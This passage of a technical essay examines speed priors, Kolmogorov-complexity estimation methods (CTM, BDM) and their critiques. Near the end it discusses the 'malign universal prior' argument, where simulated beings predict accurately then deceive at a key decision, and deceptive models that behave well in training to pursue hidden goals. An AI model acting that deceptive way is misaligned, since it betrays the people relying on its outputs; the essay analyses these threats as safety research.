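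Determinism is an assumption here, so the absence of true randomness is not evidence for the speed prior. We can still ask which explanation of random-looking data the prior would favour without that assumption. Suppose physicists have recorded a million such bits. The bits might come from real coin flips, or from a generator with 1,000 bits of code and a 128-bit seed.

- Under $S$, each possible sequence of flips has a weight of about $2^{-2{,}000{,}000}$, and all $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ of them together have $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The generator has a weight of $2^{-2{,}256}$ for each seed, or $2^{-2{,}128}$ over all seeds. The generator is far more likely.
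- Under $S_{Kt}$, the flips together have a weight close to 1, and the generator has $2^{-1{,}000}$ over all seeds. Real coin flips are far more likely, as they are under the universal prior.

Including running time would change these figures by a few dozen bits at most. The preference for pseudorandomness therefore comes from counting length twice and has little to do with speed. Anyone who prefers $S_{Kt}$ because it predicts random sources better has no reason to expect neutron decay to be pseudorandom.

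A direct test of the prediction would search records of decays for a pattern. A short program that predicted future decays would be strong evidence for the claim, but a failed search would show little, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that no fixed amount of searching can refute the claim. The records may be incomplete, and a simple rule is hard to recognise from a few scattered terms of its output. A short, fast generator can also be cryptographically secure, in which case no feasible search would find it.

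Experiments on entangled particles offer another kind of test. John Bell proved in 1964 that instructions carried separately by each particle cannot explain the correlations between their measurements. A deterministic explanation therefore seems to need a hidden signal between the particles, even though quantum theory does not let anyone use the correlations to send a message.

*Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (2016) proves that a computable mechanism could not keep such a signal hidden. Given any upper bound on the mechanism's running time, two experimenters could extract the signal and use it to communicate faster than light. A fast pseudorandom universe would satisfy such a bound. *Impossibility of memory in hidden-signaling models for quantum correlations* (2020) extends the result to uncomputable mechanisms, provided they have memory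 of earlier rounds of the experiment.

A supporter of Schmidhuber's prediction must therefore either expect faster-than-light messages to be possible or reject one of Bell's assumptions. The obvious one to reject is the assumption that experimenters choose what to measure independently of the hidden mechanism. If one program computes the whole universe, it computes their choices too, and could coordinate them with the particles without any signal.

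## Estimating complexity in practice, from 2007

Computing the weight of a string of a million zeros under Schmidhuber's speed prior would take a hundred billion years. Estimating the complexity of real data requires a faster method, and most people use a file compressor. For strings too short to compress, Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil proposed in 2007 running an enormous number of tiny programs and counting how often they print each string.

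### What a compressor measures

A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe the original completely, so their combined length is an upper bound on $K$. Because unpacking is fast, this length is also an upper bound on $K^t$ for a modest time limit.

The bound can be very loose. ZIP-type compressors look for repeated passages, so they shrink a million zeros to a little over a thousand bits. They leave the first million bits of pi at about the same length, because those bits repeat no more than coin flips do, although their $K$ is a few hundred. Vitányi (2020), in *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?*, accepts that nobody can know how close a compressor gets to $K$. He defends the method by assuming that natural data contain no "complicated mathematical constructs" such as pi, and mostly have the kinds of regularity that a good compressor finds.

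Compressors also estimate the complexity of short strings poorly, because a compressed file has a fixed overhead that is large compared with the string. Zenil (2020) reports in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* that compressors are of little use below about 1,000 bits, and that they sort the 4,096 strings of 12 bits into only two to four groups. Many sequences of interest are that short. In one experiment, researchers tested whether ants take longer to communicate a more complicated route through a maze, and each route was just a few left and right turns.

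### Counting the outputs of small machines

By the coding theorem, $K(x)$ is within a constant of $-\log_2$ of the probability that a random program prints $x$. The *coding theorem method*, or CTM, estimates this probability by experiment.

The main experiment, by Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, used Turing machines with five states and two symbols. Such a machine needs a rule for each of the ten combinations of state and symbol. A rule either writes a symbol, moves left or right and enters one of the five states, which gives 20 options, or writes a symbol and halts, which gives two more. There are therefore $22^{10}$ = 26,559,922,791,424 machines. The procedure was as follows:

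1. Use symmetry to avoid running mirror images, and discard machines that have no halting rule. This leaves about 5.6 trillion.
2. Start each machine on a blank tape and run it until it halts, enters a loop that is easy to recognise, or reaches 500 steps.
3. If it halts, record the contents of the cells its head has visited.
4. Let $D(x)$ be the share of halting machines that output $x$, after adding back the cases left out by symmetry. Then $\mathrm{CTM}(x) = -\log_2 D(x)$.

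This took 18 days on 25 processors. The machines printed 99,608 different strings of 1 to 49 bits, including every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings.

| String | Share of halting machines | CTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 2.51 |
| 00 or 01 | 9.96% | 3.33 |
| 000 | 2.37% | 5.40 |
| 010 | 2.20% | 5.51 |
| 0000 | 0.41% | 7.93 |
| 0001 | 0.34% | 8.19 |
| 010101010101 | about 1 in 130 million | 26.99 |
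| 011100100011 | about 1 in 26 billion | 34.60 |

The order looks sensible and is much finer than a compressor's, with 36 groups among the 12-bit strings. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2016) describes one of its surprises, the string 001010110101, which many small machines print even though it appears random by a statistical test.

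The values themselves are harder to interpret, so for most purposes CTM is a way to rank strings. Only 212 of the 99,608 strings have a CTM value below their length, and 12-bit strings get values between 25.6 and 37.5 bits.

### The step limit and the fifth busy beaver number

The *busy beaver number* for $n$ states is the most steps that any $n$-state machine takes on a blank tape before halting. For four states it is 107, so a four-state machine that is still running at step 108 will never halt. In 2012 nobody knew the number for five states. The longest known run was 47,176,870 steps, but there might have been a longer one. Soler-Toscano and colleagues chose a cutoff of 500 steps.

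To estimate what this missed, they fitted an exponential curve to the running times and concluded that only a fraction $6 \cdot 10^{-173}$ of halting machines run for longer than 500 steps. That can't be right, because in their own test on 12.3 billion machines, 50 halted between steps 500 and 5,000. The curve fits the very short runs, which are by far the most common, but is no use for predicting the long ones. At the observed rate, tens of thousands of five-state machines halt after the limit.

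This makes no difference for common strings, but the rarest strings in the table each come from fewer than a hundred machines, so a few missed machines could change their values.

In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge gave a computer-checked proof that 47,176,870 is the most steps a five-state machine can take before halting. Any that runs longer will run forever, so $D$ can now be computed exactly for five states, without guessing a limit. This won't be possible for six states, because a six-state machine found in 2022 halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on).

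The five-state record-holder is also a slow program that prints a shallow string. After 47 million steps it leaves 12,289 cells on the tape, nearly all of them repetitions of 001. A short, fast program can print the same string, which makes it shallow in Bennett's sense. Fast machines account for almost all the weight in the CTM table, so among programs this small, penalizing running time would hardly change the ranking of the common strings.

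### From 12 bits to longer strings

To handle longer strings, Zenil and colleagues cut them into blocks that the CTM table covers, usually of 12 bits. The *block decomposition method*, or BDM, adds up the values of the distinct blocks:

$$\mathrm{BDM}(x) = \sum_i \bigl(\mathrm{CTM}(x_i) + \log_2 n_i\bigr),$$

where block $x_i$ occurs $n_i$ times. A repeated block costs only the bits needed to count it.

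Take 24 alternating bits, 0101…01. They consist of two copies of 010101010101, so BDM is $26.99 + \log_2 2 = 27.99$. Zenil and colleagues work through 18 alternating bits with overlapping blocks, where a 12-bit window slides along one bit at a time. It finds 010101010101 four times and 101010101010 three times, which gives

$$26.99 + \log_2 4 + 26.99 + \log_2 3 = 57.57.$$

The shorter string thus gets twice the value of the longer one. Overlapping blocks make BDM overestimate complexity because it counts nearly every bit several times. If the blocks don't overlap, BDM underestimates complexity because the value doesn't depend on the order of the blocks.

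This fault is serious for long strings. There are only 4,096 different blocks, and each adds at most 37.5 bits plus the logarithm of its count, so the BDM of a million-bit string cannot exceed about 171,000 bits.

| String of a million bits | K | ZIP-type compressor | BDM without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | tens of bits | about a thousand bits | about 42 |
| Coin flips | about a million bits | about a million bits | between 120,000 and 172,000 |
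| Pi | a few hundred bits | about a million bits | almost the same as coin flips |
| The slow string $s$ | 100 bits | about a million bits | almost the same, if its blocks are as evenly spread |

So BDM alone is not an upper bound on $K$. Zenil and colleagues prove an upper bound, but it includes an extra term for the number of ways to arrange the blocks. For a million coin flips, recording the arrangement takes more than 980,000 bits, several times the BDM value.

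BDM doesn't distinguish pi from coin flips either. It depends only on how often each block occurs, and in a million bits of pi every 12-bit block occurs about as often as it does in coin flips. For long strings, BDM captures algorithmic information only within single blocks, though Zenil describes it as combining the best of the statistical and algorithmic approaches.

### Vitányi's objections and Zenil's reply

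In 2020 Vitányi called CTM popular with authors who "do not care about theoretical niceties" and argued that nobody can prove it correct. Zenil published a rebuttal within two months.

The most damaging objection concerns the constant in the coding theorem. This constant includes the bits needed to describe the codeword-reserving machine from the theorem's proof, and Vitányi puts it at much more than 100 bits. All the CTM values in the table are below 40, so the possible error is larger than any of them. Zenil replies that every method has an unknown constant, including compressors, and that the papers on CTM have always said so. He adds that very different models of computation, such as cellular automata and tag systems (which rewrite a string by deleting symbols at one end and adding them at the other), rank short strings similarly.

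This defends the ranking fairly well. Nothing in the theory predicted the agreement, which suggests that simple models of computation are biased towards similar strings. But it does not justify treating the values as estimates of $K$. The comparison with compressors is also uneven, because an added constant matters more for short strings. An unpacking program of 100,000 bits adds a tenth to the description of a million random bits, while a constant of 100 bits makes the figure for a 12-bit string meaningless.

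Vitányi also argues that small machines do not supply the universal distribution. On his reading, CTM gives the $i$th machine a weight of $1/i$, and these weights add up to infinity, although probabilities must add up to no more than 1. Zenil answers that each table adds up to 1 by construction and was never meant to be the universal distribution. He is right about the sum, because $D(x)$ is a share of a finite number of machines. But the coding theorem is about the universal distribution, so it doesn't apply to $D$ if $D$ is something else.

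One half of the connection still holds. Because $D$ is computable, the universal prior is at least a constant times $D$, so $K(x)$ is at most $\mathrm{CTM}(x)$ plus a constant. This bound adds little for a 12-bit string, since $K$ is at most a little over 12 bits plus a constant anyway.

A third dispute is about which universal machines qualify. Vitányi describes a machine that accepts a program only if it is typed twice. It can still run every program, but it doubles every complexity, so the invariance theorem fails for it. Zenil considers such machines artificial and suspects that natural ones avoid this problem, which is plausible but remains a conjecture.

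Vitányi's other objections are weaker. He complains that the CTM papers use the phrase "the shortest program" when there may be several, but this affects no result. He also says the experiments cover only strings of up to 5 bits, but the 2012 table includes strings of up to 49 bits. Zenil fairly answers that short strings were the whole purpose.

Zenil then criticizes compressors. He argues that assuming nature contains no pi means giving up the one thing that distinguishes $K$ from ordinary statistics. He mentions the 332,000 integer sequences then in an online encyclopedia, most of which have a simple rule and no repeated passages. This is a strong point against compressors. CTM can in principle find a small machine that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, where a compressor finds no pattern. But it can do so only for outputs short enough to be in the table, and BDM doesn't extend this ability to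 long strings.

Vitányi prefers methods backed by proofs. One of these takes a string of $n$ bits and computes a list of about $n^2$ candidates that is guaranteed to contain a nearly shortest program for the string. Zenil objects that nobody has put this to practical use. A more basic difficulty is that there is no way to tell from the list which candidate is the right one. For a string of a million bits, the list would have on the order of a trillion entries.

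### What the validation experiments test

Soler-Toscano and colleagues checked the five-state table against the earlier four-state one, which contains 1,832 strings. For strings of 3 to 8 bits, the four-state frequencies explain 99.2% of the variation in the five-state ones. Much of that is because short strings are more common than long ones in both tables, but the figure is still between 93.6% and 99.9% for each length separately. The rank correlation over all 1,832 strings is 0.93, and no CTM value differs by more than about 5 bits.

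These figures are impressive evidence that the method is stable. Four-state machines make up only a tiny fraction of the five-state set, so the two tables did not have to agree. However, both tables use the same kind of machine and the same rule for reading the output. Soler-Toscano and colleagues take the 5 bits as an estimate of the constant in the invariance theorem. That is too generous, because the 5 bits are the gap between two finite tables and put no limit on the gap between either table and a universal machine.

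In another test they started with even odds and calculated whether a given string was more likely to come from a five-state machine or from coin flips. For twenty zeros, the probability of coin flips was 0.006. The sixteen strings least likely to be random were all 47 to 49 bits long. This reflects length more than pattern, because the calculation gives each particular string of $l$ coin flips a probability of $2^{-2l}$. At 49 bits that is so small that any string in the table would be judged machine-made.

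Zenil, Soler-Toscano and colleagues (2012) ran a more independent check in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and an Empirical Validation of the Coding Theorem Method*, comparing CTM with compression. Single strings were too short to compress, so they joined different strings with the same CTM value into files that were long enough. Files made from strings with higher values compressed less. The paper also extends CTM to small images, using machines that move up and down as well as left and right. About 492 billion of these machines halted within 1,500 steps, and they produced 1,068,618 different patterns.

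If CTM and compression agree, CTM detects the regularities that compressors detect. But this comparison can't confirm the regularities that only CTM detects, which are the reason to use it.

### Depth from decompression time

In a 2012 paper, Delahaye, Zenil and Cédric Gaucherel also tried to measure the logical depth, as Bennett defined it, of images. They used each image's compressed file as a stand-in for its shortest program and timed how long the file took to decompress. They hoped that blank pictures and pure noise would decompress quickly, and intricate pictures more slowly. They reported that decompression time classified images differently from compressed size, and in some ways more finely.

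The differences probably have little to do with depth. Formats such as PNG are designed to unpack quickly, with a small, roughly fixed amount of work for each byte. Suppose the million bits of $s$ were the pixels of a black-and-white image. The compressor would find no pattern in the pixels and would store them almost verbatim, so the image would unpack in milliseconds even though its depth is $2^{40}$ steps. The method can only time the descriptions that a compressor finds, and a compressor misses the best description of a deep object.

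The CTM enumeration allows a more direct estimate of logical depth, because it records how long the smallest machine that prints a string takes to do so. But each machine runs for at most 500 steps, so the enumeration cannot measure depths greater than that.

### Letting blocks share code

For a 24-bit string made of 010101010101 followed by 101010101010, BDM adds the full estimated complexity of both blocks, 53.98 bits in all, although the second block is the first with 0 and 1 swapped. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, June 2026) proposed a revision, BDM 2.0, that would add only the bits needed to turn the first block into the second. If describing the swap took 5 bits, the total would fall to about 32.

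The revised method counts the full complexity of a few representative blocks and describes each of the others relative to one of them. It can relate either the blocks or the programs that print them. For example, cellular automaton Rules 90 and 91 differ in one bit but produce patterns that look very different, so relating the programs takes a much shorter description. Sakabe and colleagues prove that the new value exceeds the old one by at most an overhead for matching blocks with programs, and that it is lower whenever sharing shortens the description by more than this overhead.

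BDM 2.0 has not been implemented so far. Choosing the best representatives is NP-hard in general. The method also needs tables of how often machines print one block when started on another, and filling them requires rerunning the machines for every starting block. At 18 days per block, all 4,096 blocks would take about 200 years on the 2012 hardware, so in practice the tables would have to be estimated from samples.

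The revision would fix the fault with related blocks but would still ignore their order, because it depends only on which blocks occur and how often. Sakabe and colleagues list this among the limitations. Even with perfect tables, the revision would give a million bits of pi almost the same value as a million coin flips.

### How the estimates behave on simple strings

Almost all strings are complex, so a random sample is a poor way to compare complexity measures on the simple strings people care about. Of the $2^{200}$ strings of 200 bits, only two consist of a single repeated symbol. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, November 2026) used a method that finds simple strings. It keeps one string for each of a series of complexity limits, flips a random bit in each and accepts the change only if the string stays within its limit. Strings that are simple enough move down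 to the next limit. The researchers could then weight every level of complexity equally, rather than every string.

In 10,000 strings of 200 bits sampled this way, the number of distinct 12-bit blocks explained 99.8% of the variation in BDM. A 200-bit string has 16 full blocks. Each new block adds at least 25.6 bits and each repeat adds at most one, so the total depends mostly on the number of distinct blocks. Across the range from simple to complex strings, the CTM table, computed from trillions of Turing machines, therefore adds almost nothing to a count of distinct blocks.

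The table still matters for typical random strings. About 97% of them have 16 distinct blocks, so any difference in BDM between those comes from CTM. But differences in complexity are least interesting for typical random strings.

Erturk and colleagues also compared BDM with LZ76, an early Lempel–Ziv measure. Strings that BDM rates as simple are usually simple by LZ76 too, but many strings that LZ76 rates as simple get a high BDM value. This casts some doubt on Zenil's claim that CTM and BDM generalise statistical compression, since a generalisation should detect every pattern that the compressor detects.

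BDM is also sensitive to small changes in simple strings. Flipping one bit of a random 200-bit string changes its BDM by 1.5 bits on average, but the average change is 19 bits when every level of complexity is weighted equally. When the five measures in this comparison were put on a common scale, a form of block entropy was the steadiest, closely followed by context tree weighting, a compressor that predicts each bit from the bits just before it. Both are purely statistical, so neither would distinguish the digits of pi from random digits.

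## Whether an ideal reasoner should penalise slow hypotheses, from the 2010s

Compressors and tables of small Turing machines leave out slow programs because they take too long to run. This practical limit on the people making the estimates doesn't imply that slow programs are less likely to have produced the data.

People may penalise running time because they think slow hypotheses are less likely to be true, because slow hypotheses take too long to use, or because they are describing a search, such as Levin's, that reaches fast programs before slow ones. As an example of the second reason, a forecaster can believe the full equations of fluid motion and still run a coarser model to finish the forecast in time. Only the first reason concerns what to believe. The other two would not matter to an ideal reasoner who could run every program instantly and see which ones never halt, so a good test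 of the first is whether such a reasoner would have any use for a speed prior.

### With unlimited compute

The speed prior $S_{Kt}$ divides each program's weight of $2^{-|p|}$ by its running time. Every running time is at least one step, so the universal prior gives every string at least as much weight as $S_{Kt}$ does. The weights of $S_{Kt}$ add up to less, so a fair comparison should rescale them, but this changes little. Filan and colleagues showed that $S_{Kt}$ is computable, so the rescaled version is a computable distribution, and the universal prior never falls below such a distribution by more than a constant factor.

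If fast programs are more likely to generate the data, exactly as they are under $S_{Kt}$, a reasoner who starts from the universal prior without knowing this loses only a fixed number of bits, however much data comes in. That number is roughly the length of a program that computes $S_{Kt}$.

The opposite mistake can lead to far more errors. A very slow program can print, at every step, the bit to which $S_{Kt}$ gives less weight. On that sequence, a reasoner who relies on $S_{Kt}$ never does better than guessing, while the universal predictor makes a bounded number of errors.

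An ideal reasoner need not decide in advance whether fast hypotheses are more likely to be true, because the universal prior already includes that possibility. If they are, using the universal prior instead of a speed prior adds at most a fixed amount to the total prediction loss. A speed prior could still make a difference where data are too scarce to make that amount negligible, for example on the question of how the universe as a whole came about.

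### The cost of simulating physics

The main argument against the claim that slow hypotheses are less likely to be true is that our best physical theories seem very slow to run. Physicists needed supercomputers to calculate the proton's mass from the theory of quarks, and nobody counted the computing time as evidence against the theory. One commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) objects that a limit on running time would usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis, because it is "insanely compute inefficient".

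Quantum theory makes the problem much worse. Describing the state of $n$ two-state particles generally takes a list of $2^n$ numbers, so each added particle doubles the list. Some methods save memory by recomputing the numbers when needed, but every known general method for an ordinary computer takes exponential time.

Suppose a theory needs $2^{300}$ steps to produce its predictions, as an exact simulation of about 300 such particles would. The form of the penalty determines how much this counts against the theory.

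| Penalty for $t$ steps | Bits, for $t = 2^{300}$ | Data needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| $\log_2 t$ | 300 | a few hundred measurements |
| $t^{1/10}$ | about a billion | at least 134 megabytes |
| $\sqrt{t}$ | about $10^{45}$ | at least one bit for every 100,000 atoms in the Earth |
| $t$ | about $2 \cdot 10^{90}$ | more bits than there are particles in the observable universe |

Data can offset the penalty on a slow theory when that theory predicts better than its rivals. Suppose the slow theory correctly gives one of two outcomes of each measurement a probability of 90%, while a fast rival gives each outcome 50%. Each measurement then favours the slow theory by 0.53 bits on average, so about 565 measurements offset a penalty of 300 bits.

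If the penalty is one bit per step, no realistic amount of data would let the slow theory make up for its running time by predicting well. A program that contains $n$ bits of data verbatim prints them in about $n$ steps, so its score is around $2n$. The slow theory can beat this program only when $n$ exceeds $2^{299}$, or about $10^{90}$ bits. Even if the penalty is one bit per billion steps, the theory needs about $10^{81}$ bits of data. For the slow string $s$, a reasoner using the one-bit-per-step penalty would also prefer the verbatim program, which scores about two million, to the 100-bit program, which scores about 1.1 trillion.

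A logarithmic penalty therefore looks harmless, but $2^{300}$ steps is a low estimate, since even a speck of dust has far more than 300 atoms. If the hypothesis has to simulate the roughly $10^{80}$ particles in the observable universe exactly, it needs something like $2^{10^{80}}$ steps, and even a logarithmic penalty is then about $10^{80}$ bits. No observer could collect enough data to overcome that.

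Someone who uses a speed prior will therefore end up with approximations, such as a program that uses quantum theory for small systems and cruder rules for large ones. Another commenter on Wyeth's post is content with this, arguing that most science outside particle physics consists of finding good approximations and that what matters is that the predictor works.

That commenter's own method takes all $N$-bit programs, weights them equally and discards any that run for more than $T$ steps. If a $k$-bit program predicts well within these limits, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the $N$-bit programs begin with it, so the combined predictor's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about $k$ bits.

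This is a sound defence of a time limit for making predictions, but it does not support the claim that slow theories are less likely to be true, because scientists comparing theories do not add up the lengths of the approximations they use to apply each one. They can use a fast approximation and still believe the slow theory behind it, and they use that theory to work out where the approximation will fail.

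### Computability and a universe on a budget

Filan and colleagues give a practical reason for penalising time, which is that it makes the prior computable. This lets a reasoner with a huge but finite computer know how accurate an approximation is.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two replies in a standard defence of Solomonoff's method conflict, because computable approximations to the prior do not always converge. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine by saying that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by saying that computable approximations exist.

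But computability concerns the resources a calculation needs. A reasoner's inability to finish a calculation is no evidence about which programs produced the data. The practical gain is also small, since computing $S_{Kt}$ is hopelessly slow.

Schmidhuber argued that slow hypotheses are less likely to be true. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* starts with an observer who wants to know which universe this is. Given that the observer exists, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each universe containing such an observer proportional to its prior probability, so the prior is in effect a theory of everything. If a Great Programmer with limited resources computes our universe, perhaps only as a by-product of some other search, universes that take longer to compute should get a lower prior.

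The conclusion follows if such a computation exists and its resources are limited in the way Schmidhuber supposes. Nobody has independent evidence for either assumption. Resources could also be limited in many other ways, most of which would not give a penalty of $1/t$.

Quantum physics appears to require a vast amount of computation, which is evidence against a tight limit on computation, at least if an ordinary computer does the computing. A supporter of the speed prior could reply that the computer is a quantum one, which could probably simulate $10^{80}$ particles in a number of steps polynomial in that number. Even $10^{240}$ steps would add only about 800 bits to the score, compared with $10^{80}$ bits on an ordinary computer. Changing from one ordinary machine to another shifts $Kt$ very little, but the shift from an ordinary machine to a quantum one is not guaranteed to be small.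 The reply therefore chooses the machine to fit the physics, so the resulting prior is no longer much use for predicting which physics to expect.

### Programs that contain reasoners

A very different argument for penalising time is that the universal prior might be dangerous to use. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that some of its most heavily weighted programs would contain intelligent beings who deliberately steer its predictions. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) fills in the details. The argument runs as follows:

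1. Someone uses the universal prior to predict data that matter, such as the output of a camera, and will act on the predictions.
2. The direct program for these data simulates our universe and then picks out the camera. The laws of physics may be short, but it takes many bits to locate one camera among everything else that exists.
3. Other short programs simulate other universes. For one based on Conway's Game of Life, Xu estimates that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and a procedure for reading out bits take about 16 bytes in all, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.
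4. Given enough time, intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes and spread. They discover that their physics is very simple, and realise that a program for their universe has a high weight in the priors that people elsewhere use.
5. They work out which places in their universe a simple program would read its output from, and take control of them.
6. They also work out who uses the universal prior for important decisions, simulate those users' worlds and write out accurate predictions. Their program's weight therefore holds up as data come in.
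7. At a decision they care about, they write a false prediction that leads the user to do what they want.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then starts to deceive need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because it contains nothing about deception. The program specifies a universe, and the beings in it choose that strategy themselves.

The beings also have an advantage over the direct program because they can ignore every target that is no use to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important, so concentrating on those cases gains them between 30 and 40 bits. Christiano points out, in a comment on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, that a civilisation with only a 1% probability of making the attempt loses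 only about seven bits of weight.

These figures are very rough. Xu's estimate allows for an 8-by-8 square of Life cells, and nobody knows whether any pattern in a square that size would lead to intelligent life. The argument also depends on how many bits it takes to locate the camera, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### How a time penalty might block the argument

The programs in this argument are slow compared with the direct program, which only has to simulate our universe. Each one simulates another universe until intelligence has evolved and spread, and the beings in it may then have to simulate ours as well.

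Under a logarithmic penalty, if the indirect program takes a million times as long as the direct one, its penalty is only 20 bits larger. It would have to take between a billion and a trillion times as long to lose an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. A program that runs a whole extra universe could quite possibly take that long, but this is far from certain.

The penalty has a larger effect on waiting. To give the beings time to evolve, the program has to start reading its output very late. Xu notes that this adds few bits to the program's length, because very large numbers, such as the busy beaver numbers, have short descriptions. Under $S_{Kt}$, however, waiting until step $2^{1000}$ adds 1,000 bits. Intelligent life would therefore have to evolve fairly quickly.

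In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor doubts that a speed prior would work, because a program could use a compact, efficient method of reasoning to conclude that aliens probably control what happens next, without simulating their universe. A commenter asks how the program could know what the aliens would write without simulating them. Predicting their exact messages does seem to require something close to a simulation, but a program can change a prediction with only a rough idea of what the aliens want, just as people lock their doors without simulating a burglar.

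A time penalty may even favour programs that can reason and do research, and such programs might have goals of their own. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to write down, and the fast approximations scientists have derived from them take 100,000. A speed prior gives little weight to the laws, because they are slow to run, or to the approximations, because they are long. A third program could contain the laws and a 10,000-bit method for doing research, and use them to derive the approximations. Even if the research takes $2^{60}$ steps, this program scores around 11,060, while the approximations written out in full score at least 100,000.

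A much harsher penalty would exclude all such programs. Taylor reports a suggestion by Christiano that neural networks are probably safe from this problem if the strength of every connection is stored separately. Each step of computation then adds to the length of the description, so a long computation has no short description. This is close to a penalty of one bit per step, which also excludes theories that we have good reason to believe, such as quantum physics. However, a penalty mild enough for data to overcome it in the case of our physics may not exclude a moderately slow program that reasons about its user.

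### Objections to the argument itself

The need for a time penalty would disappear if the argument for malign influence failed, and several critics think it does.

Cohen objects that the beings cannot know how a program reads its output from their universe, because nothing inside the universe depends on it. In one example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". Guessing all of them correctly, out of $3^{80}$ possibilities, is worth about 127 bits, much more than the advantage from choosing targets.

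Christiano replies that the direct program has a similar problem, because almost no simple way of reading bits from a universe picks out one particular camera. The beings can also influence many possible output rules at once, without finding the actual one, for instance by controlling the most energetic events in their universe or by building enormous structures. The argument then depends on whether the share of output rules that the beings can control is larger than the share that read the camera. Christiano is confident that it is. This seems plausible for a civilisation that controls most of its universe, but neither side has calculated the shares for even one simple machine.

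In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects more generally that it is hard to see how one member of a huge collection could reason about a search through the whole collection well enough to steer it. One reply compares the beings to an expert who is one of ten advising a government and can guess what will make officials trust one adviser over another. But an adviser knows roughly how officials think, whereas the beings would have to predict an uncomputable prior from inside one of its programs. Another reply accepts much of the criticism and blames the set-up for leaving unexplained how anyone could have access to such a prior.

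Wyeth began as a sceptic and came to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff's predictor is modelled as being outside the world, so its prior does not build in the fact that its data come from a sensor attached to a computer on an inhabited planet. Specifying that information takes extra bits, but a program full of beings who care only about influencing decision-makers supplies much of it without those extra bits. Still, Wyeth lists many conditions for this to happen. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life early and have computing power to spare, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival civilisations attempting the same thing.

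Wyeth adds that the influence should fade, because each important moment that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis of interference, and moments simple enough to be worth singling out become rarer over time. Wyeth's best guess is that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

The theorems about prediction errors don't settle the matter, because they bound a predictor's total loss but not when the loss occurs. A malign program could predict perfectly for years, then make one false prediction when it matters most, and still stay well within the bound. This applies to predictors with a time limit as well as to Solomonoff's.

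Even if the argument succeeds, it is not evidence that slow hypotheses are false. If beings elsewhere simulate worlds like ours in large numbers, a reasoner should take seriously the possibility of being in a simulation. If they do not, the universal prior weights the programs wrongly, and running time is only a rough guide to which weights are wrong. Someone who adopts a time penalty for this reason accepts possibly worse predictions in some worlds in exchange for safety.

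### Speed penalties and deceptive models

AI safety researchers have proposed a similar use for speed penalties in training neural networks. They worry about *deceptive* models, which have goals their developers did not intend and behave well in training only because they have worked out that this serves those goals. Such a model has to reason about why it should appear to cooperate as well as do the task, so it should be slower than a model that only does the task. Training that selected the fastest model at a given level of performance might therefore avoid deceptive ones.

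A limit on the longest running time lets a model use spare time on easy inputs, for example to plan, whereas a penalty on the average running time would discourage this on every input.

The main objection to a speed penalty is that the fastest way to do well in training is a lookup table. A million stored examples, arranged as a search tree, take only about 20 comparisons to search. The table is not deceptive, but nothing in it applies to new cases. Developers who want a model that generalises must also penalise length, which again favours short programs that reason.

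For a wide enough range of tasks, the fastest model of reasonable size may be one that searches for a method as each task comes up. A speed penalty would favour a quick search, but a quick search may well find the simplest method that works instead of the fastest. The penalty on the searching model would then no longer apply to the method it finds, and that method could be deceptive.

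## Whether neural networks favour short or fast programs, from 2018

Most neural networks already have a limit on how much they compute for each input, and a speed penalty against deceptive models would tighten it. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. A standard network with 100 million weights does around 100 million multiplications for every input, however hard the task is. Training changes the weights but not the amount of computation, so it can only find functions that are fast to compute.

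Usually an enormous number of these functions fit the training data equally well. It is an open question whether networks favour the ones with short programs or the ones that take few operations to compute.

### What circuit size charges for

A *circuit* computes a function with AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. Circuits have no loops, so a step that a program repeats a thousand times must be copied a thousand times in a circuit. For example, a program can check whether a string contains an odd number of 1s (its parity) by keeping a single bit and flipping it at every 1. A circuit needs four gates for each of these steps, so it grows with the length of the string, while the program stays almost the same size.

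The table compares circuit size with the quantities used to define $K$ and $Kt$. Its last two rows give two ways to find one requested bit of the slow string $s$.

| Method | Program length | Length plus log of time | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 1,000 bits, with a loop | tens of bits | about 12 more | about 4,000 |
| Parity of a million bits, with a loop | tens of bits | about 22 more | about 4 million |
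| A bit of $s$, by running its program | about 100 | about 140 | over a trillion |
| A bit of $s$, from a stored table | about a million | about a million | a few million |

$K$ and $Kt$ both rank the 100-bit program for $s$ far ahead of the stored table, but circuit size ranks the table ahead by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The penalty of one bit per step also favoured the verbatim program.

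A small circuit also has a fairly short description. Each of its $T$ gates has one of three types and at most two inputs, so there are at most $(3T^2)^T$ circuits of that size, and about 21,500 bits can specify one with 1,000 gates. A learner that favours small circuits therefore favours functions that are both short and fast. Jacot (2026) points out in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* that such a learner does worse than one that finds the shortest program mainly when the function's running time is much larger than the length of its description.

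### Loops and written reasoning

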